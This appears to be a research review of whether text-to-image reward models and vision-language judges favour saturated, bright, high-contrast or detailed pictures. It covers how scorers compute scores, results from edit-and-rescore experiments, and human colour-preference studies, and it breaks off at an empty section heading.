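# Preference of image reward models for saturated, high-contrast and highly detailed images

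## How image scorers work and how colour, contrast and detail are measured

An image scorer, or image reward model, is a neural network trained to predict how much people will like a picture. It takes the picture, usually with the text prompt behind it, and returns its prediction as a single number. Because human opinions are slow and expensive to collect, developers of text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX use scorers to rank generators, select training pictures from large collections, and train generators directly by adjusting them until their pictures score higher.

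Image scorers are useful only to the extent that their scores match what people like. The scores may partly reflect simpler properties, namely strong colour, hard contrast and busy detail. Findings on this conflict. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, generated pictures in rounds, keeping the top-scoring one each time, and found that PickScore, a widely used scorer, led to excessive colour saturation. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, used nine scorers to prepare training data for inpainting models, which fill in missing regions of a picture. They found that PickScore tended to disfavour bright, vivid pictures, while another scorer, HPSv2, tended to favour them. Interpreting such disagreements requires some knowledge of how a scorer turns pixels into a number and how "saturation" and "detail" are measured.

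### Scorers and their training data

Most scorers start from CLIP, a pair of neural networks from OpenAI. One network turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the other turns an image into a vector of the same length. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web so that the vectors of matching texts and images point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is used to measure how well an image fits a prompt. This process uses no data on human preferences, and CLIP similarity predicts them only weakly. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), it agreed with human choices between two images 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

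The best-known aesthetic predictor is a small network that LAION, a group that publishes open image datasets, trained on top of CLIP's image vector to predict people's ratings of a picture's appeal. It does not use the prompt, so its score depends only on the picture. *HPS v2* (tgxs002, 2023), the official repository of HPSv2, lists the predictor's agreement with human choices as 76.8% on a test set full of images from older generators, close to the 78.1% of a single human annotator. On a newer test set, with images from ten better generators, the figure falls to 57.8%. This is probably because a much weaker generator produces visibly worse pictures whatever the prompt, whereas appearance alone settles few choices between images from good generators.

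Preference scorers are trained on human choices instead of ratings. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues hired trained annotators, who rated images for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness and then ranked four to nine images per prompt. A ranking of *k* images yields up to *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and 8,878 prompts gave 136,892 pairs. The scorer uses BLIP, a network similar in purpose to CLIP. BLIP lets text and image features interact, and a few final layers then produce the score. The model overfitted so quickly that Xu and colleagues froze 70% of its transformer layers, so most of its visual processing is still BLIP's.

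In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained PickScore on the choices of people using a web application. Users typed their own prompts, saw two images and clicked on the one they preferred, or declared a tie. The training set holds 583,747 such examples from 4,375 users. The model is CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP, fine-tuned for 4,000 steps, which took less than an hour on eight GPUs. PickScore scored 70.5% at predicting users' choices, on a measure that gives half credit for ties, compared with 68.0% for human annotators who did not know what the user had in mind. It often chose a more attractive image than CLIP-H did, sometimes one that followed the prompt less faithfully.

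HPSv2 is another fine-tuned CLIP-H. Annotators produced its data, about 798,000 choices over 430,000 images, by ranking several generators' outputs for the same prompt. Version 2.1, released in 2024, uses what its repository describes as higher-quality training data. MPS, also based on CLIP, scores several dimensions of preference separately. Unusually among scorers, it has a separate target for *detail*, which the others can only reflect in an overall score. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a "condition mask" that hides the prompt words irrelevant to the dimension being scored. MPS then computes the score by comparing patches of the image with the remaining words.

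Newer scorers replace CLIP with a vision-language model, a general model that processes images and text together. HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL-7B with a few extra layers that produce the score. Under the same training conditions, a CLIP version reached 63.5% accuracy on the HPSv3 test set and the Qwen version reached 76.9%. Ma and colleagues also expanded the data to 1.17 million comparisons and added 57,759 high-quality photographs so that the scorer would learn from real pictures as well as generated ones. They selected those photographs with an aesthetic predictor, keeping the top-scoring tenth in each subject category.

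Yuan and colleagues also tested UnifiedReward, a single model for assessing both image generation and image understanding, and VQAScore, which scores an image by the probability that a question-answering model says "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. For evaluation, they added GPT-4 as a vision-language judge. Such a judge needs no dedicated preference training. The developer writes an instruction and the model returns a rating, so the rating depends partly on how the instruction is worded.

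### From a score gap to a probability

A preference pair records which image won, and not by how much. To learn scores from such records, the developers of preference scorers use the Bradley-Terry rule, which ties the scores r_A and r_B of two images to the chance that a person picks A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% probability of winning. The higher-scoring image's probability rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. ImageReward's loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the winner's probability, which is 0.31 if the model gave the winner 73% and 1.31 if it gave the winner 27%. The loss does not depend on why an image won. If winners in the training data tend to be more colourful than losers, a network can lower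 its loss by scoring colourful images higher, even if voters chose them for other reasons.

PickScore's formula looks different but comes to the same thing. It multiplies the text vector by the image vector and by a learned scale factor T, and then applies a softmax to the two images:

exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(s_A) gives the Bradley-Terry rule. When two images tie, the target is 50% for each, which pulls their scores together.

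The scale factor makes tiny differences between cosines large enough to be useful. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a PickScore of 20.52 for an attractive face from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a 2022 generator, and 20.03 for an unattractive face from the far newer GPT-Image-2. CLIP's scale factor is 100, so the underlying cosines are about 0.2052 and 0.2003, a difference of 0.0049. Without scaling, the rule would give the first image a 50.1% probability of being preferred. With scaling, the difference is 0.49 and the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−0.49)), or 62%.

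Other scorers rate the same two faces on different scales. ImageReward gives them 0.79 and 0.51. THUDM's *image-reward 1.5*, the scorer's software package, describes its scores as roughly normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The gap of 0.28 corresponds to a probability of 57%. HPSv2.1's scores, 0.30 and 0.26, are closer together, but they are raw cosines. Multiplying them by CLIP's factor of 100 makes the gap 4 and the probability about 98% (between 95% and 99%, given the rounding). All three scorers and MPS rate the older generator's face higher despite its visible flaws, but with very different degrees of confidence.

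The rule uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing. The same score can therefore mean different things for different prompts, and tgxs002 warns users to compare images only within a prompt and not to compare scores between versions 2.0 and 2.1. Across the generators in the repository's benchmark, average scores run from 23.55 to 27.86 under version 2.0 and from 14.51 to 31.34 under version 2.1. The second range is almost four times as wide, so a one-point gain that is large under version 2.0 is modest under version 2.1.

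The last layers of HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) produce a mean and a spread for each image, and the model predicts which of two images people will prefer by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over both distributions. Uncertainty moves the predicted probability towards 50%. If the means differ by 1 and each image has a standard deviation of 1, the probability is about 68%, compared with 73% without uncertainty. The software package that accompanies the paper reports only the mean as the score, so a user comparing two scores cannot see the uncertainty.

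These percentages are not necessarily the share of ordinary viewers who would agree. Of their annotated pairs, Ma and colleagues trained only on those where confidence among the annotators exceeded 95%. Leaving out the close calls probably teaches a scorer to put wider gaps between scores than a typical viewer's choices would justify. Even trained annotators often disagree. In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators picked the same image in about 65% of pairs.

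### What reaches the network

Software shrinks each picture to a fixed size before scoring it. The default is 224 pixels in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, according to its *image preprocessing* documentation. CLIP's standard procedure, reproduced in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.afineclip_model*, scales the shorter side to the fixed size and crops the picture to its central square. HPSv2.1 instead shrinks the longer side to this size and fills the rest with black bars, according to Pref-Restoration's *hpsv2_scorer.py*, a third-party version of its scoring code.

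| Scorer | Working size in pixels | Treatment of a picture that is not square |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity, LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore | 224 × 224 | Scale the shorter side, crop the centre |
| ImageReward | 224 × 224 | Scale the shorter side, crop the centre |
| HPSv2.1 | 224 × 224 | Scale the longer side, pad with black |
| HPSv3 | 448 × 448 | Keep the original proportions |

For a wide picture of 1024 × 576 pixels, the central crop removes 44% of the scene, all of it at the left and right edges. Padding keeps the whole scene, but 44% of the network's input is then black. Depending on the scorer, framing can therefore change a score by removing content or by adding black areas. A wide picture that keeps its proportions cannot measure 448 × 448, so HPSv3's figure probably means a budget of about 200,000 pixels.

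Shrinking an image removes fine detail but leaves broad areas of colour, overall brightness and the contrast between large regions almost unchanged. Going from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 merges about 21 original pixels into one. A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, so any texture that repeats more often than every nine original pixels is lost, including film grain, skin pores and the weave of a fabric seen from a distance. HPSv3's larger input merges about five pixels into one, so it preserves patterns that repeat as often as every four to five original pixels. A scorer that responds to "detail" at 224 pixels is responding to fairly coarse structure and has no direct access to the extra resolution of a very large image.

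### Measuring colour, contrast and detail

Low-level statistics use only pixel values and don't depend on recognizing what the picture shows. In the formulas below, R, G and B are a pixel's red, green and blue values, and Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B is its luma, a weighted measure of brightness.

| Property | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | HSV saturation of a pixel, averaged over the image | S = (max − min) / max, over R, G and B |
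| Overall colour | Colourfulness index of Hasler and Süsstrunk | M = √(σ_rg² + σ_yb²) + 0.3 √(μ_rg² + μ_yb²), with rg = R − G and yb = (R + G)/2 − B |
| Contrast | RMS contrast | C = √(average of (Y − Ȳ)²), where Ȳ is the mean luma |
| Sharpness | Laplacian variance | Variance over the image of L = Y_up + Y_down + Y_left + Y_right − 4Y |
| Complexity | Compressed file size | Bytes per pixel, at a fixed format and quality setting |

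(HSV is a way of describing colours by hue, saturation and value, where value is simply the largest of R, G and B. In the colourfulness index, σ stands for a standard deviation over the image and μ for a mean.)

Two experiments can both report a 40% increase in saturation and still have scored different images, one darker than the other, because there is more than one way to raise saturation. For example, a sandy orange pixel with R = 200, G = 150 and B = 100 has an HSV saturation of (200 − 100)/200 = 0.50. Multiplying that saturation by 1.4 while keeping hue and value fixed gives (200, 130, 60), with a saturation of 140/200 = 0.70. This also darkens the pixel, lowering its luma from 159 to 143, although its HSV value is still 200. Many image editors instead raise saturation by pushing each channel away from the pixel's own grey level. With the same factor of 1.4, that method gives roughly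 (216, 146, 76), which has a saturation of 0.65 and the original luma of 159.

HSV saturation also behaves oddly in dark colours. A nearly black pixel of (20, 10, 10) has the same saturation, 0.5, as a clear pink of (200, 100, 100), so a night scene can have a high average saturation while looking almost colourless. The colourfulness index avoids this because it uses absolute differences between channels. It is also higher when colours vary, because a picture of red and green patches contributes through both terms, while a uniform orange wall contributes only through the second, which has a weight of 0.3.

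The remaining measures are not independent. Multiplying every luma value by 1.2 brightens an image and also raises its RMS contrast by 20%, provided no pixel hits the maximum. It also raises the Laplacian variance by 44% without adding detail, because variance grows with the square of the values. Random noise increases both Laplacian variance and compressed file size, though most viewers would not call noise detail. A larger file can also reflect either more objects or finer texture on a single object, so file size does not separate the two.

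Researchers who edit one property should therefore check whether the others have changed. It also makes sense to compute sharpness and complexity after the scorer's own resizing. Grain can give an image a very high Laplacian variance at 1024 pixels but disappear at 224, so the score would be compared with detail the network never received.

### Two meanings of bias

"Bias" in a scorer can mean two things. *Dependence* means that the score changes when a statistic such as saturation changes and everything else stays the same. Editing an image and scoring it again is enough to show this. *Exaggeration* is the stronger claim that the score changes more than people's choices do, or in the opposite direction. Showing exaggeration requires comparing scores with people's choices, preferably on the same pairs of images.

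The Bradley-Terry rule puts scorer responses and human preferences on a common scale. If a saturation edit raises an image's PickScore by 0.49, for example, the scorer is in effect forecasting that 62% of people will choose the edited version. If 62% do choose it, the scorer's response to saturation matches human preference. If 55% choose it, the human preference corresponds to a gap of only ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, so the scorer's response is about two and a half times too strong. If 40% choose it, the scorer's response is in the wrong direction. However, some scorers may be overconfident about everything, as HPSv2.1's 98% for the pair of faces suggests, and such a scorer will seem to exaggerate the effect of any property tested. A fair comparison therefore first measures how far the scorer's forecasts overshoot on ordinary pairs, then checks whether they overshoot by more for saturation or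 contrast.

Facial attractiveness, which is not a low-level statistic, affects both human rankings and image scorers' ratings. Mannering and colleagues had 47 participants rank sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real faces, people tended to rank those they found more attractive higher, even when the instruction mentioned only fidelity and quality. The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and scored the results. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of the five preference scorers they tested, from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. These results do not show whether the scorers exaggerate the human preference, because a correlation with the strength of an edit and a difference in human rankings are not in the same units.

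PickScore and HPSv2 gave conflicting results in Yuan and colleagues' inpainting experiments. Two scorers with opposite preferences on brightness and colour cannot both match the same viewers. Each could still match the people whose votes trained it, since those groups differed, as did the pictures they saw and the instructions they were given. Instructions can affect rankings. In Mannering and colleagues' study, attractive faces gained more when participants ranked by aesthetic preference than when they ranked by fidelity. A claim that a scorer favours colour more than people do is therefore only as definite as its account of which people were asked and what question they answered.

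## Editing an image and scoring it again

The most direct way to test whether a scorer depends on a property is to change that property in one picture and score the picture again. The experimenter keeps the scene and the prompt fixed and records the difference:

Δ = r(edited picture, prompt) − r(original picture, prompt)

Whatever the original and edited images share, such as subject and composition, affects both scores and mostly cancels out when they are compared. Comparisons between different pictures lack this advantage. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Mingyang Xu (2026) first compared 54 generated portraits of people with different skin tones and found no significant relation between skin tone and score. Lighting and rendering also varied between pictures, which probably hid any effect. When Xu instead lightened or darkened the skin within each picture, the change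 had a clear effect on the score.

It helps to apply an edit at several strengths and in both directions. If a scorer gives any edited picture a lower score than the original, an experimenter who only increases saturation will conclude that saturation lowers scores, and one who only reduces it will conclude that saturation raises them.

### Saturation

*Guidance Matters* (2026), a study of how the guidance scale affects scores, includes a test of saturation in an appendix. The researchers took 20 random photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions, and rescored each one at several levels of saturation with HPSv2 and ImageReward. For each photograph they computed Spearman's rank correlation between saturation and score. The correlation is +1 if the score rises with every increase in saturation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and near 0 if there is no consistent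 trend.

| Scorer | Significant rise | Rise, not significant | No rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 14 photographs | 1 | 5 |
| ImageReward | 14 photographs | 2 | 4 |

The researchers used a significance level of 0.05, at which about one photograph in 20 would pass by chance if saturation had no effect. Fourteen passed, but comparing 14 with one greatly overstates the evidence, because the 0.05 level assumes that without a real effect the scores would come in random order. A scorer's output tends to change smoothly as a picture changes smoothly, so many photographs will show a steady rise or fall even if the scorer has no general preference for saturation. A stricter comparison assumes that each photograph's score is equally likely to rise or fall, so about ten of the 20 would be expected to rise. HPSv2's score rose for 15 photographs and ImageReward's for 16. Counts at least that high would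 occur by chance about 2% and 0.6% of the time, respectively. This is still reasonable evidence that both scorers tend to favour more saturated photographs.

The test does not measure the size of the effect. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so a photograph that gains a thousandth of a point at each step gets the same +1 as one that gains a whole point. It can also hide a turning point. Suppose the score rises over six levels of saturation, then drops at the seventh to between its values at the fourth and fifth. The correlation is still 0.89, which is significant.

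The appendix does not give the range of saturation levels. If half the versions were paler than the original, the upward trend could simply mean that both scorers give washed-out photographs lower scores, not that they favour oversaturated ones. The researchers did not run the test on PickScore, MPS or HPSv3. PickScore is the most important omission, because it tended to disfavour vivid pictures in Yuan and colleagues' inpainting experiments. A companion test on generated pictures varied the guidance scale and produced similar counts, but guidance scale alters much besides saturation.

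These results don't show that the scorers are wrong, because a higher score is an error only if people disagree with it or the prompt asked for something else. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested the second case by giving scorers an ordinary picture and a deliberately unattractive one that the prompt had requested. PickScore scored the requested picture higher 85.1% of the time and ImageReward 76.2%, but HPSv2.1 did so only 56.5% of the time, not much better than guessing. The two pictures differed in many ways, so these figures don't show how much of the problem is due to colour.

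### Brightness, gamma and bounding boxes

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) edited pictures to see whether vision-language judges would rate them higher. They generated 500 pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in five categories: people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. For many of them, they changed details of the prompt before generating, so that the pictures would match the original prompt to varying degrees. Eight judges scored every picture from 0 to 5 before and after each edit.

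Brightness adjustment makes the whole picture lighter or darker. Gamma correction raises each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a chosen power, which shifts the mid-tones but leaves pure black and pure white unchanged. Hwang and colleagues also added black borders, drew boxes around the objects named in the prompt (except in outdoor scenes), and ran the pictures of people through a beauty filter. They also overlaid text, although text is not a low-level property. The table gives the percentage change in each judge's average score, from the least favourable category to the most favourable.

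| Judge | Brightness | Gamma | Black borders | Bounding boxes | Beauty filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.1 to +6.4 | −0.9 to +7.3 | +1.6 to +11.1 | −1.5 to +18.0 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +1.7 to +11.1 | +1.4 to +10.9 | +2.3 to +17.1 | −8.0 to +6.6 | +2.9 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 to +13.7 | +0.1 to +15.4 | −6.1 to +13.7 | +5.7 to +80.2 | −8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 to +2.7 | −0.5 to +3.5 | −4.1 to +1.6 | +0.8 to +41.4 | −0.5 |
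| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.0 to +4.9 | +0.3 to +4.2 | +0.8 to +5.2 | −6.9 to +5.3 | +3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.4 to +15.8 | +0.8 to +9.8 | +1.2 to +20.9 | −5.8 to +28.4 | +3.8 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | +1.8 to +6.6 | 0.0 to +3.1 | +2.3 to +7.4 | +2.9 to +5.7 | +2.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.1 to +9.7 | −0.3 to +4.5 | −2.1 to +4.1 | −5.2 to −0.4 | −4.2 |

Across the 40 combinations of eight judges and five categories, the average score rose in 35 after the brightness edit, in 34 after gamma correction and in 33 after black borders. The way the researchers chose the edits accounts for some of this apparently consistent preference for brighter pictures. For brightness and gamma, they tried 16 factors, from 0.9 to 2.3, and reported only the most effective one for each judge and category. For the borders, they tried seven thicknesses. Even if an edit only changed a judge's score at random, the best of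 16 attempts would nearly always score higher than the original.

The edits that involved no such search did worse. Bounding boxes, which one researcher drew by hand, raised the average in 21 of 32 combinations and lowered it in 11, including all four with LLaVA-OneVision. The beauty filter raised the score for four judges and lowered it for the other four, which is no better than chance.

In six of the 40 combinations, the most effective "brightness" edit had a factor below 1, which made the picture darker. GPT-4.1-mini gave its highest scores for people and for outdoor scenes when the pictures were 10% darker. LLaVA-NEXT gave its highest scores in every category at factors between 2.0 and 2.3. Doubling the brightness turns everything above half brightness white, so this judge seems to prefer very bright pictures, even overexposed ones. Its scores rose by only 1.8% to 6.6%, however, and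 the preference may not be for brightness itself, because the edit also changes contrast.

Some of the percentages exaggerate the changes because the starting scores were low. GPT-4o's average for animals rose from 0.67 to 1.19 when the pictures had boxes, which is a 78% increase but only about half a point on a five-point scale. Its largest gain was for indoor scenes, where the average rose from 1.14 to 2.05.

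Hwang and colleagues call such gains unfair, which is probably right for some edits but less clear for others. Their human annotators rated only how well a picture matched its prompt, but the instruction to the judges also mentioned quality, so a judge can score a brighter picture slightly higher and still follow the instruction. Boxes may also help a judge find and count the objects. Human ratings of the indoor scenes averaged 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the boxes moved GPT-4o's average closer to that figure. This does not mean the individual scores became more accurate, and the researchers did not report how well the judges' scores correlated with the human ones. People may not share the judges' preference for brightness. In *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025), participants who edited pictures to make them more beautiful left the average lightness about the same.

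### Faces

Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes, some of them closer to colour and surface appearance than to the shape of a face, in 100 celebrity photographs, each 256 pixels square. They used a diffusion autoencoder, a network that re-creates a picture with a chosen attribute stronger or weaker. They edited each attribute at four random strengths per photograph, which made 16,000 edited pictures, and scored all of them with the same caption, "a photo of a face".

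The strength of the lipstick edit had a correlation of 0.51 with PickScore, and rosier cheeks had a correlation of 0.41 with HPSv2.1. Plain CLIP, which isn't trained on human preferences, had negative correlations of −0.31 for lipstick and −0.33 for heavy make-up. PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP, so its higher scores for lipstick probably come from the human choices it was trained on, although the two CLIP models may differ in size.

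The researchers list only the five strongest correlations for each scorer. Skin smoothness and lighting were not among the 40 attributes, and the nearest ones, "pale skin" and "blurry", do not appear in any of the lists. Their absence limits how strongly they could correlate with the scores. Blurriness could correlate with ImageReward at no more than 0.27 in either direction, and with PickScore at no more than 0.51.

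The edits probably changed more than the intended feature. A network that has learned from celebrity photographs which features go together may also smooth the skin or soften the light when it adds lipstick. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may have altered other aspects of appearance and quality. The correlation for lipstick may therefore partly reflect these other changes.

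Xu avoided this problem by changing pixel values directly. The main experiment used 210 photographs of real faces and four scorers, with "a photo" as the prompt for those that need one. Xu made the skin lighter or darker by up to 15 points on a lightness scale from 0 to 100, then did the same to everything except the skin. Two other edits changed the whole picture. One rotated all the hues by up to 30 degrees without changing lightness, and the other blurred the picture. Xu reports the results as an index of how far the score drops on both sides of the original. The index is positive if edited versions score lower than the original and negative if they score higher.

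| Edit | LAION aesthetic predictor | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lightness | +0.074 | +0.088 | +0.013 (not significant) | −0.0008 |
| Lightness of everything else | +0.060 | +0.108 | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.0020 |
| Hue | +0.032 | +0.095 | −0.040 | −0.0039 |
| Blur | +0.436 | −0.354 | +0.162 | −0.0132 |

Every edit lowered the LAION predictor's score, and blur lowered it about six times as much as a change in skin lightness. PickScore gave lower scores when lightness or hue changed, whether the picture became lighter or darker. Both scorers seem to score unedited photographs higher, rather than simply scoring brighter pictures higher, at least for ordinary photographs of faces and changes of this size.

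ImageReward and the LAION predictor penalised blur, as expected, but PickScore rewarded strong blur. If the index is an average drop in score, PickScore's result amounts to a prediction that about 59% of people would choose the blurred face. This may partly reflect a preference for smooth skin, since blur also smooths the skin and Xu blurred only faces.

HPSv2's values are probably small because its scores are usually unscaled cosines, though Xu takes them to mean that the model is practically insensitive. On PickScore's scale, its value for blur is −1.32, equivalent to predicting that 79% of people would choose the blurred version. On this reading, HPSv2 favours blurred faces more than PickScore does, and it also slightly favours pictures with the wrong hues. HPSv2 appears to be overconfident, so the direction of its preference is more reliable than the 79% figure.

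Another of Xu's experiments shows that an edit can change an image's score by distorting the image. Xu stretched or squeezed the torsos in 54 generated pictures of people, and three of the four scorers gave their highest scores to the untouched pictures. This was mainly a response to signs of editing rather than a preference for average builds. Changing a torso's width also bends whatever surrounds it, and scores tended to fall as this distortion increased (correlation −0.40). Once Xu controlled for distortion, most of the effect of width disappeared.

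In the other experiment, Xu applied the skin-lightness edit to both generated and real faces. On generated faces, the LAION predictor clearly favoured the darker versions. On photographs, it favoured the lighter versions, by a margin between six and seven times smaller. A result from one kind of picture may therefore not hold for the other. This is also a concern for the saturation test, which used photographs, because most people use HPSv2 and ImageReward to score generated pictures.

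### Sharpening, contrast and resolution

No published experiment appears to have sharpened a picture, or changed only its contrast or only its resolution, and then recorded how its preference score changes. Blurring and sharpening need not have opposite effects on the score, since sharpening can add halos around edges that blurring does not. Gamma correction changes average brightness as well as contrast, so it does not isolate the effect of contrast.

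The nearest evidence on sharpening comes from *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a study of a system that repairs poor-quality pictures and has a judge score the result. Of the low-level properties examined, changes in sharpness correlated most strongly and consistently with gains in the judge's score. The relationship between saturation and score differed between real photographs and artificially degraded ones. However, the system could change several properties at once, and it started from pictures that needed repair. Sharpening a blurry photograph usually improves it, so the result does not show that the judge would also reward sharpening an already sharp picture.

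An experiment on resolution would have to account for the scorers' preprocessing. Enlarging an image from 1,024 to 2,048 pixels should have almost no effect on its score if the scorer shrinks every image to 224 pixels, unless the enlargement also changes the image's content. A useful test would need to shrink images below 224 pixels or use HPSv3, which has a larger input size.

### Position and cropping

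Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, tested whether scores depend on where an object is in the frame. They took photographs with one main object and simple captions such as "There is a dog", cut out the object, and moved it to each corner of its own background. The five scorers they tested, including CLIPScore, which is based on CLIP similarity, measure how well a caption fits a picture. None is a preference scorer.

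Moving the object from the top left to the bottom right raised scores by about 7% to 9%, although the caption was equally true in both places. Rotating the picture by 10 degrees shifted scores by 4% to 6%, and turning it upside down raised them by 6% to 8%. Blurring the picture had a smaller effect than moving the object, which suggests the change in score was not just a reaction to lower image quality. The researchers found the same pattern after removing the images with the worst visible seams around the moved object.

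If PickScore responded in the same way, a score of 20.5 would change by 8%, or 1.6 points. That difference corresponds to a prediction that 84% of people would prefer the picture with the object at the bottom right. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on PickScore or any other preference scorer. Centring also seems untested, since Agarwal and colleagues placed the object only in the four corners. They found that scores were highest when the object filled 50% to 70% of the picture, but they compared different photographs, so the objects may have differed in other ways.

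Agarwal and colleagues showed people 480 pairs of captioned images that differed in the image or in the wording of the caption. In 96.6% of the pairs, most people rated the caption as fitting equally well in both versions. A caption can describe an upside-down dog as accurately as an upright one, so the change in score is an error for a scorer that measures how well the caption fits. But a preference scorer would have good reason to give the upside-down dog a lower score, because most people would like that picture less.

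Cropping is the only kind of edit for which researchers have collected human choices on a large scale. In *CropReward*, Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026) had 14 cropping systems each propose a crop for each of 1,019 photographs. Including the original, each photograph had 15 versions and 105 possible pairs, for a total of 106,995 pairs. For every pair, people chose the version they preferred or declared a tie. The researchers then scored each version using a form of the Bradley-Terry rule that allows for ties. They fixed the original's score at zero, so a positive score means that people preferred the crop to the original.

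Existing models that rate a picture's appeal agreed with these choices only to a limited extent. In one example, VILA, an aesthetic model trained on people's comments on photographs, gave the top rank to a crop that people liked less than the uncropped picture. Sheng and colleagues point out that such a model scores each crop in isolation, with no information about what was removed. Preference scorers have the same limitation, except that a prompt may mention something that was cropped out.

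Before the experiment, Sheng and colleagues removed about half of their initial collection of photographs because cropping would have helped them little or made them worse. An aesthetic model that favours tighter framing would therefore probably seem more accurate on the remaining photographs than on ordinary ones, which are more often best left uncropped. Even on the remaining photographs, the best cropping systems sometimes produced crops that people liked less than the originals.

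## What people prefer in controlled viewing experiments

Judging whether a reward model overrates the appeal of colour or contrast requires knowing how much people like them. Psychologists and display engineers have measured this since at least the 1990s by editing a picture without changing its content and asking viewers to judge the versions. They mostly used photographs and paintings, and many of the viewers were university students.

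### Colourfulness and naturalness

In *Naturalness and image quality* (1995), De Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya had ten people rate edited photographs of natural scenes for quality and for naturalness. Some edits made a picture more or less saturated without changing its lightness, by scaling each pixel's chroma. Chroma is a colour's distance from grey in a colour space where equal distances look about equally different. Other edits shifted the hues.

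Ratings of preference and naturalness both dropped as soon as the hues moved away from the original. Changes in chroma lowered them less, and people tended to prefer pictures slightly more colourful than the ones they found most natural.

*Naturalness and Image Quality* (de Ridder, 1996) describes a later experiment that varied saturation at several levels of lightness. At every lightness level, quality and naturalness rose with saturation and then fell, although viewers continued to see the colours getting stronger. The preference for slightly unnatural colour was clearest at the original lightness and weakest in the darkest versions.

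In *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images* (Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues, 2009), twenty employees and students at Philips Research rated two scenes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 times the original chroma. Quality ratings were highest at 1.2 and naturalness ratings at 1.0. Both were lower at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8. Because the chroma levels were widely spaced, quality could peak anywhere between about 1.0 and 1.4.

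The gap between quality and naturalness was very small, and it was statistically significant for stereoscopic images but not for flat ones, so the rise and fall is the firmer result. Still, *Perceptual quality of color images of natural scenes* (Fedorovskaya, Blommaert and de Ridder, 1997) also found that people generally preferred a picture more colourful than the original.

Kuijsters and colleagues were testing a theory that image quality depends on how easily viewers can tell the objects in a picture apart and how well the picture matches their memory of real things. Raising chroma moves the colours further apart, which makes objects easier to distinguish but eventually worsens the match with memory. Shifting the hue does not separate the colours overall, so it only worsens the match. The results for depth fit the theory less well. The researchers expected depth to improve both naturalness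 and quality, but moderate depth made the scenes look more natural without raising their quality ratings.

The hue results are among the few that can be compared directly with scorers. ImageReward and HPSv2 gave slightly higher scores to the versions with shifted hues in Mingyang Xu's edited photographs of faces. If people's hue preferences for natural scenes also hold for faces, these two scorers rate hue shifts in the opposite direction from people.

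### Where the turning point lies

The best level of saturation depends on the picture. Kalenova, Toivanen and Bochko varied the colours of several scenes and found one version of each that viewers rated highest. That version was close to the original for some scenes and far from it for others. In *Subjective matters*, Fedorovskaya and de Ridder (2013) review experiments in which extra colourfulness raised both quality and naturalness for every scene except a professional portrait that was already highly saturated.

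One reason for the variation is that viewers are stricter about some objects than others. *Color reproduction and the naturalness constraint* (1999) reports that people agreed more about what looked natural for skin, grass and sky than for a shirt. It suggests that the most critical object determines how natural the whole picture looks. If so, a small increase in saturation could spoil a portrait by turning the skin orange, while a picture of painted balloons could still look natural after a much larger increase.

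Not every experiment has found that ratings fall when chroma exceeds the level viewers like best. In *Subjective evaluation of natural high‐saturated images on a wide gamut display*, Kumakura, Schmid and colleagues (2019) first measured this level, then had viewers judge versions above and below it. Ratings of how pleasant and how stirring the pictures were did not drop above the preferred level. Whether viewers preferred the original or a more saturated version depended on how saturated the original was.

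The display may explain part of the disagreement. Kuijsters and colleagues clipped colours that their display could not produce. Clipping can turn different shades of strong red into a single shade, so ratings may have fallen at 1.8 times the original chroma partly because viewers disliked the lost shading. A wide-gamut display can show stronger colours without clipping them. The questions also differed, and a viewer can find a picture pleasant but still give it a low mark for quality.

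### Pleasant and unpleasant scenes

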